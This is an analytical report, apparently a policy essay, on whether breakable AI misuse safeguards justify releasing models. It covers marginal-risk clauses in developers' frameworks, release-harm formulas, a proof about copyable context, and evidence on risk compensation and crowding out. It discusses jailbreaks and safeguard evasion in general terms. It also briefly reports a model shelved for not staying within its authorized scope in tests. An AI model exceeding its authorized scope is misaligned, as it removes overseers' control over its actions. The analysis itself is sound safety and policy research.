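The argument is weaker if the alternative is a closed model whose developer could strengthen its safeguards. xAI, for example, could reduce the weaknesses in Grok 4.5's safeguards with defenses its rivals already use. If another company cites those weaknesses to justify relaxing its own safeguards, an attacker will still have a model to turn to after xAI improves Grok.

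It fails altogether when two developers use it about each other. Suppose A and B both give 10 units and the next best model gives 4:

| Developer A adds perfect safeguards | Developer B adds perfect safeguards | Uplift left to the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 10 |
| Yes | No | 10 |
| No | Yes | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 |

Each developer can truthfully tell a regulator that its safeguards would change nothing while the other developer's model has none. If the regulator accepts both arguments, attackers keep 10 units, whereas requiring safeguards at both companies would leave them with 4.

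The argument can also let risk rise in small steps. If every developer promises to add no more than 1 unit to what is already available, ten releases in a row can take attackers from 4 units to 14 without anyone breaking the promise.

Rating scales for jailbreaks can have the same problem. In its explanation of the Frontier Model Forum's framework, Tom's Hardware includes language models with fewer safeguards among the alternatives whose availability makes a jailbreak less serious. Weak safeguards at one company could therefore lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks at its competitors.

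A developer can avoid most of this by comparing its model with a fixed list of tools from a stated date, and by counting only alternatives that nobody can withdraw. FAR.AI's minimal standard also avoids it, by comparing each developer's defenses with those its better-protected competitors already use. The model with the weakest safeguards fails that standard, whereas under the marginal-risk argument other developers can use it to excuse their own weak safeguards.

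### Frameworks that allow weaker safeguards

Several developers have written the marginal-risk argument into their safety frameworks.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

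The announcement is the most valuable of these conditions because it would let outsiders challenge the decision. The requirement to have stronger safeguards than the other developer offers less protection than it seems to. If a rival's model lets through 10 units of misuse, OpenAI could comply by letting through 9. A company might cite results like FAR.AI's for Grok 4.5 to invoke such a clause, but they would establish only that Grok's safeguards were weak. The company would still have to show that Grok gave attackers as much uplift as its own model would.

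Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. The company could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and created a serious risk, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to that risk would then be small. In return, it would acknowledge the total risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.4 has a similar effect without requiring a rival to act first, because its stricter standard is only a recommendation. For novel weapons, there is therefore no point at which outsiders could see Anthropic lower its safeguards.

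Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser than OpenAI's. It says the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones, which could excuse almost any shortfall as long as one competitor has not done so. Meta's February 2025 framework takes competitors into account earlier, when the company decides how dangerous a model is. Its most serious category is for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. A model that could help cause one might stay out of that category because a competitor's model could do the same, and Meta would then have no safeguard requirement to lower.

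## Whether breakable safeguards justify release

If tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, developers' safety frameworks allow its release once the developer has added the required safeguards. OpenAI followed this rule when it put GPT-5.6 on general sale.

Anthropic, which published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, describes such rules as "if-then" commitments. It wanted them to make safeguards a condition of launch so that staff would build them sooner. The company says this worked, because the rule led it to develop the classifiers that block requests about chemical and biological weapons. But a rule that gets safeguards built can still be a poor guide to whether a particular release is safe.

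### What the rule permits

A release is permissible once the developer has met its own conditions. It is safe only if the harm that remains is acceptably small.

Sometimes the developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial finished. In these cases Anthropic adds the safeguards as a precaution.

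The required safeguards can also fall behind the model's capabilities. Anthropic plans to keep its biology classifiers at least as robust as the first generation of those classifiers. If the next model could do three times as much harm and its classifiers let through the same share, say 5%, the remaining harm would triple while Anthropic still met its standard. A framework may also not require any safeguards against a particular harm. For example, Anthropic's policy would have allowed it to release Claude Fable 5 without the extra cyber safeguards.

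Anthropic has also changed its standard for acceptable risk. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures kept risks "below acceptable levels". Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it aims to make sure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs, and it promises to publish its reasoning on whether the benefits justify the risks. The older standard, taken literally, limited risk regardless of the benefits, while the newer one allows a larger risk if the benefits are also larger.

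### When safeguards lower total harm

Developers usually defend safeguards by comparing the protected model with the same model unprotected. That comparison leaves out how the safeguards affect the decision to release. If a company would otherwise have withheld the model, adding safeguards can increase total harm.

Let H be the harm expected from releasing the model with no safeguards, counting only harm that attackers couldn't cause with other models. Let e be the share of that harm that the safeguards block. Let p0 be the chance that the developer would release the model without the safeguards, and p1 the chance that it releases the model with them.

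- Without safeguards, the expected harm is p0 × H.
- With safeguards, it is p1 × (1 − e) × H.
- The safeguards lower total harm only if p1 × (1 − e) is less than p0, which means e > 1 − p0/p1.

Here p0 is the probability that a developer releases a model if it has no safeguards, and p1 is the probability if it does. If p0 is 0.3 and p1 is 0.9, the safeguards must block more than two thirds of the model's harm to reduce expected harm. If p0 is 0.1, they must block more than 89%. If the developer would have released the model anyway, p0 equals p1 and any protection helps. If it would never have released the model unprotected, p0 is zero, and release adds harm even if the safeguards block 99% of it.

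In the worked example based on Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the safeguards blocked 92% of the harm, but only 79% when more attackers were willing to persist. Both figures are high enough if p0 is 0.3, but only 92% is high enough if p0 is 0.1.

Two people can therefore agree on every jailbreak test result and still disagree about the release because they estimate p0 differently. Someone who expects commercial pressure to lead companies to release any profitable model will put p0 close to p1 and welcome almost any safeguard. A person who thinks the company or a government would otherwise have held the model back will want the safeguards to be nearly perfect.

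Nobody can observe p0 directly, and it depends on the period considered. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from the general public in April 2026, which suggests that its p0 over a few months was low. Over several years, with rivals releasing similar models, it was probably higher.

The formula also makes safeguards look better as the developer becomes more reckless. If a developer becomes more willing to release models unprotected and p0 rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the share its safeguards must block drops from 89% to 33%. The calculation is useful to an official who has to take a company's behaviour as given and wants to know whether encouraging safeguards will help. It is a bad defence for the company itself, because the company chooses its own p0.

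### The removal of Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's old policy was the clearest public evidence that any developer's p0 was low. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said its safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models outgrew the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that commitment.

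Anthropic gave several reasons. It had expected that reaching a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but ambiguous test results made a weak case to outsiders. The political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. As an example, Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which calls the strongest level of protection against model theft "currently not possible". The company said it could have defined its future safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

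Its main argument is that a company pausing alone would let less careful rivals set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In version 3.4, Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

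Williams and Freund give another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had crossed a high threshold could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to announce it. Removing those consequences could lead the company to assess risks more honestly.

The pledge was also weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this to any rival about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would pause, so the change troubled them less than it did some other critics. They think being honest about constraints is better than retaining a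 promise the company wouldn't keep.

They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Deploying a model in breach of a pledge would have caused a scandal, but publishing a report that rates the risk as high and justifies the release anyway probably won't. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless.

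For misuse, the effect on p0 depends on the harm. Anthropic still commits to its existing protections against known biological and chemical weapons whatever its rivals do, so p0 there has probably changed little. For more advanced dangers, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals had none. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead, so release without strong safeguards has become the default for those dangers.

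The company has since shown that it can hold back without a pledge. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that late in 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks is a lot when leading US companies are often only a few months apart. The delay was mainly to improve alignment and protection against theft, so it is some evidence that the company will accept setbacks for safety, but very little evidence about whether it would withhold a finished model because customers could misuse it.

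### Counting the benefits of release

The formula for e includes only harm, but withholding a model also means that nobody benefits from it. A developer also has options between releasing it to everyone and releasing it to no one. Suppose an unprotected public release would do 100 units of harm and 40 units of good. Adding classifiers that sometimes block honest users would reduce the good to 36 units. Releasing the full model only to vetted users would do 16 units of good and 2 units of harm, with the harm coming from a few users who misuse it or lose their passwords.

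| Option | Good | Harm | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted users only | 16 | 2 | +14 |
| Public, safeguards block 60% of harm | 36 | 40 | −4 |
| Public, safeguards block 70% | 36 | 30 | +6 |
| Public, safeguards block 90% | 36 | 10 | +26 |

On these invented numbers, public release is better than withholding if the safeguards block more than 64% of the harm, but better than vetted release only if they block more than 78%. A developer that compares public release only with withholding, when vetted release is also possible, therefore uses too low a threshold.

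The table also shows that safeguards can be better than what the developer would otherwise have done and still not justify releasing the model. Suppose the developer would have had a 30% chance of releasing the model unprotected, and has a 90% chance of releasing it with safeguards that block 60% of the harm. The safeguards improve the expected net result from −18 to −3.6, but releasing the model is still worse than withholding it.

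Only benefits that the protected version delivers should count in favor of release. In its launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that its protein experts had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that nine of 14 protein targets had yielded strong candidates. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology questions to an older model, so the public release gave outside biologists little of that benefit. It gave software engineers nearly all of the benefit in their field. The payments company Stripe said Fable 5 had finished in a day a code change that would have taken a team over two months.

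### What developers chose in 2026

Developers tried four arrangements during the year.

| Model | Who got the dangerous abilities | What the arrangement relied on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Selected cyberdefenders and makers of critical software | Vetting |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Vetted users of Mythos 5, with the public getting Fable 5 | Classifiers for the public, vetting for the rest |
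| GPT-6 Astra, September | A small group of testers for the full cyber abilities | Refusals and classifiers for the public, vetting for the rest |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No public release | Withholding the model |

Mythos Preview avoided the hardest question about classifiers because only a selected group had access, so nobody else could attack them. This disadvantaged everyone outside the group, including small organisations that also needed to find flaws in their software. Amodei has listed the delay in releasing Mythos among the decisions that cost Anthropic a good deal. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly but thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to make several of them. If that was true of Mythos, the delay is weaker evidence of a low p0.

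Offering Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5 keeps most of the benefit of a general release and limits the most dangerous abilities to people Anthropic knows. But anyone who can get past the classifiers can use the same powerful model.

OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra, which it named as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, one step above High. It still released the model but, as Axios reported in September, limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

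GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of the four that its developer withheld from everyone outside the company, and misuse wasn't the reported reason. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Classifiers that screen customers' requests are a poor remedy for a model that exceeds its instructions. The decision shows that OpenAI will withhold a model, but not that it would do so because its misuse safeguards were breakable. Gray Swan's tracker had results for GPT-6.2 Astra by late 2026, so the line of models continued.

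### Why open access leaves some help for attackers

Better classifiers might seem able to make these choices unnecessary. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026), a paper from July, presents a proof that for some requests they can't. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take one request, such as a request to analyse a software flaw, and list the answers a model could give. They might be a refusal, advice on protecting the system, an explanation of the flaw's cause, and a complete working exploit.
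2. Score each answer from 0 to 1 for its value to an honest professional, and again for its value to an attacker who puts it to the worst permitted use.
3. Assume that the request is dual use, so that every answer with some value to the professional also has some value to an attacker.
4. Choose how useful the model must be to professionals on average, and call this q. Of all the mixes of answers that reach q, find the one that helps attackers least. The help it gives them is the floor, written Γ(q), and step 3 makes it greater than zero.
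5. Assume that the evidence is copyable. An attacker can send the same request as a professional, claim the same job and answer any follow-up questions in the same way.
6. The safeguard then has nothing to tell the two apart, so the attacker can get whatever mix of answers the professional gets. The attacker's help is at least Γ(q).

Suppose the protective advice scores 0.4 for professionals and 0.1 for attackers, the explanation 0.7 and 0.3, and the exploit 1 and 0.95. If professionals need an average of 0.7, the best policy is to always give the explanation, and the floor for attackers is 0.3. If professionals need 0.85, the model has to give the exploit half the time, and the floor rises to about 0.63. Asking more questions or adding randomness to the decision doesn't lower the floor.

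The paper calls the result a trilemma. A developer can have any two of useful capability, reliable safety (keeping the help attackers get below the floor) and open access, but not all three. Refusing everything gives safety and open access, and answering freely gives usefulness and open access.

To get both usefulness and safety, the developer needs evidence that attackers can't copy, such as a verified role or a secured device. In the example, cutting attackers' help from 0.3 to 0.1 would require a credential that separates honest from malicious use with at least 60% accuracy when the two are equally common, and even that may not be enough. Cutting the help to zero would require enough honest users to hold a credential that no attacker could obtain. Stolen accounts and dishonest employees make that very hard.

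Each assumption limits how far the proof applies to real products. The floor is above zero, but it could be tiny, and the paper doesn't measure it for any model on sale. The scores measure help to an attacker, not the chance that an attack succeeds. If they counted only uplift, meaning help beyond what the attacker already had, some answers might fail the dual-use assumption. For example, a company that forbids its staff to use a Chinese model such as Kimi K2.7 could gain from getting the same analysis from Fable 5, while an attacker who already had Kimi would gain nothing.

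The assumption that attackers can copy honest users is probably the weakest in practice. The paper cites the hackers who misused Claude while falsely claiming to act for a legitimate security organisation, which shows that attackers do imitate honest users. But Anthropic caught those hackers by monitoring their use, so they hadn't copied honest behaviour perfectly over time. The proof allows for imperfect copying, which lowers the floor by at most the distance between the attacker's behaviour and a professional's. It also treats a history of use that attackers can't fake as trusted evidence. Nobody has published that distance for a deployed safeguard.

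If the assumptions hold, a developer that offers a dual-use skill to everyone can't raise e to 100% by improving its classifiers. It has to let the public model do less or find out who its users are. Fable 5 is an example of one approach and Mythos 5 of the other, which is roughly in line with the proof.

### The case for releasing behind imperfect safeguards

Defenders need the same skills as attackers and outnumber them. OpenAI says its tests suggest that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and warns that this advantage may shrink as models get better at attacking. If so, delaying release uses up the period in which defenders benefit most. Vetting programs don't reach everyone who could use that time to fix flaws. For example, a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software is unlikely to be on a list of infrastructure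 providers.

Breakable safeguards still stop unskilled people. One of Anthropic's outside testers found that Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits or evading defenses, even when the tester used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. For unskilled attackers, e was close to 100% at launch.

Developers also learn from how people use their models. OpenAI starts with strict safeguards and adjusts them based on what happens, and Anthropic uses its stored traffic to find attacks that span many requests. A company that limited a model to trusted partners would see few real attackers and learn little about how they behave.

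Amodei (2026) argues more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI risk depends on how developers build and protect their models, so people are wrong to treat it as a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero. He rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable but wants the industry to slow down. On this view, releasing a model with imperfect safeguards is acceptable if the developer has taken the time to make them good.

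### The case against

The strength of these arguments depends on the alternative to public release. Defenders of critical systems can get most of the benefit from a vetted release, which gives them the full model instead of one that refuses some of their work. A public release also benefits everyone else, and the developer should weigh that added benefit against all the extra misuse.

Releasing a model to learn from its use has a similar weakness. The developer learns how attackers behave by letting them try, and some succeed before it learns anything. The people they harm didn't agree to that risk. Anthropic and OpenAI can learn some of the same things by paying skilled testers, and neither has published evidence of how much more it learns from real attackers.

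Detection does little against someone who needs only one answer and has already copied it. A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it quickly, as Anthropic did within hours in June, but it can't take back answers people already have. An error about a safeguard against phishing is therefore much easier to correct than one about a safeguard against a new pathogen.

Developers also estimate e themselves, and they earn money when the answer favours release. Williams and Freund complain that under the new policy Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", because independent review of its risk reports applies only in narrow conditions. A developer that is slightly too optimistic about e could rank the vetted release second when it is actually the best option, without anyone outside noticing. In the invented example, this would happen if the developer estimated e at 85% when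 the true value was 70%.

The case for public release is strongest for the kind of hacking help other models already give, where mistakes are usually recoverable and ordinary defenders gain a lot. It is weakest for the design of new biological weapons, where few honest users need help and one failure could do enormous harm. Anthropic's June settings fit that distinction fairly well. Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards in August, and whether release is justified now depends on how well the narrower classifier separates ordinary biology from dangerous work.

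## Whether partial protection weakens pressure for stronger measures

Safeguards can change what people do as well as what a model does. A developer that feels protected may release more, which is how safeguards can raise total harm in the release calculation. This is risk compensation, a change in the behaviour of whoever has the protection. Safeguards may also cause crowding out, in which voters or officials see a partial fix and stop pressing for a stronger one. Critics often treat the two as one effect, although they involve different people. Economists have looked for risk compensation in road deaths for half a century, while most experiments on crowding out concern environmental policy.

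### Peltzman's study of car safety

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to install seat belts for every occupant, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, energy-absorbing steering columns and stronger windshields, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. The economist Sam Peltzman published a test of these rules in 1975.

Peltzman estimated what the highway death rate would have been without the safety rules. Using data from before the rules, he worked out how the rate had moved with income, drinking, speed and other factors, then used that relationship to predict the rate for later years. The actual rate was about the same as the prediction. His most confident conclusion, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) reprints, was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

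Peltzman accepted that the equipment protected people in a crash, but concluded that more deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars had cancelled the gain. He attributed this to drivers' "demand for risk". Driving fast saves time but puts the driver in some danger. If a seat belt reduces that danger, people drive faster, and some of the resulting harm falls on pedestrians.

The prediction is the weak point. If the equation left out something else that changed in the late 1960s, the effect of that change would look like an effect of the rules. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed out that other researchers had found that belts and the federal standards substantially reduced occupants' deaths. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer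 data and found that the rules had saved many lives, with little or no sign of an offset.

### How large the offset usually is

Seat belt laws allow a better test, because states adopted them at different times. New York passed the first in December 1984, and by 1997 every other state except New Hampshire had one. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, combined death records from 1983 to 1997 with surveys of how many people wore belts. They paid special attention to deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, because drivers' belt use can affect those deaths only by changing how people drive.

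Cohen and Einav found that deaths inside cars fell as seat belt use rose, with no statistically detectable link to deaths outside cars. Places with more belt use did have more deaths outside cars, which seemed to support Peltzman, but people also buckle up where the roads are dangerous, which would produce the same pattern. Cohen and Einav therefore compared each state with itself over time and counted only the changes in belt use that came from new laws. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the federal government's estimate of 5,536.

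Their result means a small offset is possible, but a full one is very unlikely. In one version of the analysis, a 1% rise in belt use changed deaths outside cars by −0.04%, with a margin of error of about 0.24 points either way. At the unfavourable end of that range, raising belt use from 68% to 90% would add roughly 300 deaths to the 5,000 or so that happen outside cars each year, cancelling about a fifth of the lower estimate of lives saved.

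Later research also found that seat belt laws protect occupants. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* reproduced Cohen and Einav's estimate that the laws cut occupants' deaths by 4% to 6%, then added 22 years of data. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a public record of repeated studies, puts the updated reduction at 5% to 9% for laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

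Other researchers have reached almost every possible answer:

| Study | What it examined | Offset found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peltzman | US car safety rules of the 1960s | Full |
| Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* | The same kind of rules, over time | Some, but small next to the engineering gains |
| Garbacz | Peltzman's model with richer data | Little or none |
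| Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?* | Car safety rules and speed limits | Partial but important, and imprecisely estimated |
| Cohen and Einav | Seat belt laws | None they could detect |
| *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* | Formula One racing, 1963 to 1973 | Full, for driver casualties |

Two of the six studies found a full offset, two a partial one and two little or none. Six are too few to give a reliable rate. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, a study of airbags and antilock brakes, reports that most earlier tests found some offsetting behaviour but relied on aggregate data, which can't show what individual drivers did.

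Research outside motoring mostly finds little risk compensation. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies, of which 18 did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists more reckless, three were mixed and two supported it. In PROUD, an English trial of a daily pill that prevents HIV, doctors gave the pill at once to about half of 544 men at high risk and made the rest wait a year. The men who got it at once knew they were protected, so they could have taken more risks. Three of them caught HIV, compared with 20 of those who waited, and other sexually transmitted infections were no more common among those who got the pill at once.

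The Formula One result may be the most relevant to AI developers. Racing drivers profit from extra speed and have rivals close behind, while a commuter gains a few minutes. Developers also earn money by taking more risk, and most of the harm from misuse would fall on people outside the company. These are reasons to expect developers to compensate for safeguards by taking more risk than ordinary drivers do, although nobody has measured whether they do.

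### When a small fix lowers support for a big one

Companies have a reason to restrain themselves before a government regulates them. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled how a company can prevent a law by improving just enough that campaigning for it is no longer worth the public's time and money. Their data on toxic chemicals fit the model, since companies cut emissions more where membership of conservation groups, a sign of political pressure, had grown.

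Heading off a law this way can leave everyone better off. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and the burden of campaigning for it would be 4, for a net gain of 6. If a company voluntarily offers a safeguard worth 7, the public gains by accepting it and the company avoids a stricter rule. But this only works if the public judges the offer correctly. If false assurance leads people to think a safeguard is worth 7 when it is really worth 3, they give up the campaign and end up 3 worse off than if they had won the law.

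Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion with a model that includes activists. When a regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to pre-empt public rules. According to the paper's summary on Northwestern University's website, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

These models assume that self-regulation changes what people demand. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested that assumption in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. When companies adopted relatively modest voluntary environmental programs, all three groups became less likely to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The result for officials matters most here, because they write the rules and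 might be expected to be harder to sway.

Other researchers tested the same idea on climate policy in six experiments published in 2019. The strong measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The weak one was a "nudge" that changed the default, so that electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. In the first experiments, some people could choose only whether to adopt the tax, and others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later ones, people decided on one policy and then the other, and the researchers varied the order.

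| Experiment | Supported the tax when the nudge was absent or came second | Supported the tax when the nudge was available or came first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 201 people recruited online | 70% | 55% |
| Larger repeat | 72% | 63% |
| Same repeat, with the tax's costs spelled out | 46% | 38% |
| Costs spelled out, green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Costs spelled out, retirement savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
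| Nudge first instead of tax first | 61% | 43% |
| Same test on graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Final experiment, nudge first instead of tax first | 70% | 60% |

The retirement row tests whether people simply disliked adopting two policies at once. If they did, any nudge would have lowered support for the tax, but only a nudge aimed at the same problem did. The drops in three rows (72% to 63%, 46% to 38%, and 70% to 60%) could have been due to chance, though all three were in the same direction as the larger ones.

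In the final experiment, the researchers told some participants, before they chose, that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions. Their support for the tax was 72%, about the same as among people who had considered the tax first, and support for the nudge barely changed. This suggests that honest information about a partial measure can remove most of the crowding out without turning people against the measure. Participants had generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, which is false assurance. But even people who knew the tax was more effective were less willing to adopt it once the nudge was available, so correct beliefs may not be enough if people can avoid thinking about them.

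All of these were hypothetical choices in a survey. More than half of the policy graduates had held jobs that influenced public policy, but in the survey they weren't voting on a law or answering to lobbyists. A 15-point fall in support among participants could mean a much smaller fall in the chance of a law passing, or no fall at all.

### Studies that found no crowding out

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies in which companies' announcements that they were changing a practice could increase support for a law requiring the same change, contrary to the worry that voluntary programs crowd out law. The effect depended on people's politics. One possible reason for it is that people take a company's action as a sign of a problem worth regulating. A company that already follows a practice also makes a law requiring it look affordable.

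Research on geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) is similarly split. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, studied more than 650 participants and told some of them about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Those who were told did more to cut emissions than the others, apparently because the technology alarmed them. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, surveyed 984 American adults about ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Reading about some of these methods made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly lowered support for cutting emissions. The effect was stronger among conservatives.

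In these two studies, the frightening remedy increased effort and the comforting one reduced support. If that holds for AI, how developers describe a safeguard could matter more than whether they have one. A developer that says "We block almost all biology questions because the model could help make a weapon" might raise demand for regulation, while one that calls its model "safe for general use" might lower it.

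### When crowding out outweighs the protection

A partial safeguard can still be worthwhile if it makes stronger measures less likely. Suppose that:

- the safeguard prevents a share s of the harm
- a stronger measure would prevent a larger share S
- the chance of getting the stronger measure is q0 without the safeguard and q1 with it

Without the safeguard, the expected share of harm prevented is q0 × S. With it, the share is s + q1 × (S − s), because the stronger measure adds only what the safeguard has missed. The safeguard comes out ahead if

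s > S × (q0 − q1) ÷ (1 − q1)

If a stronger measure would prevent 80% of the harm and a partial safeguard cuts the measure's chance of adoption from 30% to 20%, the safeguard has to prevent more than 10% of the harm to be worth having. If the chance of adoption instead fell from 70% to 55%, the safeguard would have to prevent more than about 27%.

A safeguard that works reasonably well therefore usually prevents more misuse than it allows by crowding out stronger measures. The dangerous safeguards are those that impress officials but stop very little misuse. The formula assumes that the stronger measure would work as intended, and it ignores timing. A safeguard that delays a law by three years does more damage if the worst misuse would happen in those years.

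### AI policy in 2026

Safeguard claims do not appear to have made US state lawmakers less willing to regulate AI in 2026, when developers were making more such claims than ever. In June, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Illinois and some other states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after President Trump warned them not to. In July, the governor of Illinois signed a bill requiring outside safety audits of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both openly endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it in May, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026).

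Visible failures also pushed OpenAI towards regulation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that after the Hugging Face break-in the company asked for a tougher version of a safety law it had opposed. In September, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) described another change of approach, over a law named after a teenager who took his own life after consulting ChatGPT.

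These events are evidence against the claim that partial safeguards stop regulation altogether. They are weaker evidence against the claim that partial safeguards lead to milder laws, because nobody knows how strict the laws would have been otherwise. A company may endorse a moderate law to head off a stricter one, as in Maxwell and colleagues' model. Forlini writes that the California chatbot law could set a national standard, and a company that expects this has a reason to help write the law. An endorsement alone therefore doesn't show whether a company is concerned about safety or fears a stricter law.

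SB 3444, an Illinois bill, comes closer to what critics fear. It would have shielded AI developers from liability for some catastrophic harms if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and later backed away from it. Under a law like this, publishing a safety report would directly weaken a stronger incentive, the threat of being sued, whether or not the developer's safeguards worked. But a developer's support for such a law doesn't show that safeguard claims persuade lawmakers to pass it.

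The White House accord of September 2026 is the nearest AI equivalent of the voluntary programs that Malhotra and colleagues studied. Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Most of the leading US developers joined, which resembles the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest crowding out. Trump opposed regulation before the accord, so it can't have caused his opposition, but it could make that opposition easier to defend. If crowding out is happening, we would expect members of Congress who once supported binding audits to start citing the accord as a reason to wait.

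The export-control directive that followed Amazon's report on Fable 5 is the best counterexample to the concern that partial protection weakens pressure for stronger measures. It shows that a broken safeguard can increase pressure, at least when the break is public and the government already distrusts the company. The end of the episode fits the concern better. According to a caption in Zimmermann's article, the US lifted the controls "after the company added more safeguards". If that was the reason, a partial fix replaced a total ban within weeks.

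### No experiment on AI itself

No published survey or experiment seems to have tested whether telling people about AI misuse safeguards changes their support for regulating AI. Polls on whether the public wants AI regulation can't show whether it does, because they don't vary what people know about safeguards.

Researchers could adapt the nudge experiments fairly easily. They would describe a powerful model to all participants and ask whether the government should require a licence before release. Before answering, one group would read nothing more, and a second would read a typical launch claim about safeguards. A third would read the same claim along with a description of the remaining risk and the testers' successful jailbreaks. A fourth would read about a safeguard against offensive language, to check whether only relevant safeguards affect support for licensing.

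If the licence had 70% support and the launch claim lowered it to 60%, the researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many members of the public is cheap, but recruiting that many officials who work on AI, whose answers would matter most, would be much harder. The experiment would also measure only opinions on the day. To learn whether safeguards weaken laws, researchers would need to compare bills before and after major safeguard announcements and record which arguments legislators gave for weakening the bills.

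## What the law requires developers to disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on what AI developers must publish about catastrophic risk, and the European Union has its own rules. All of them require large developers to describe their safeguards to the public or a regulator, but none requires developers to tell the public when someone breaks a safeguard.

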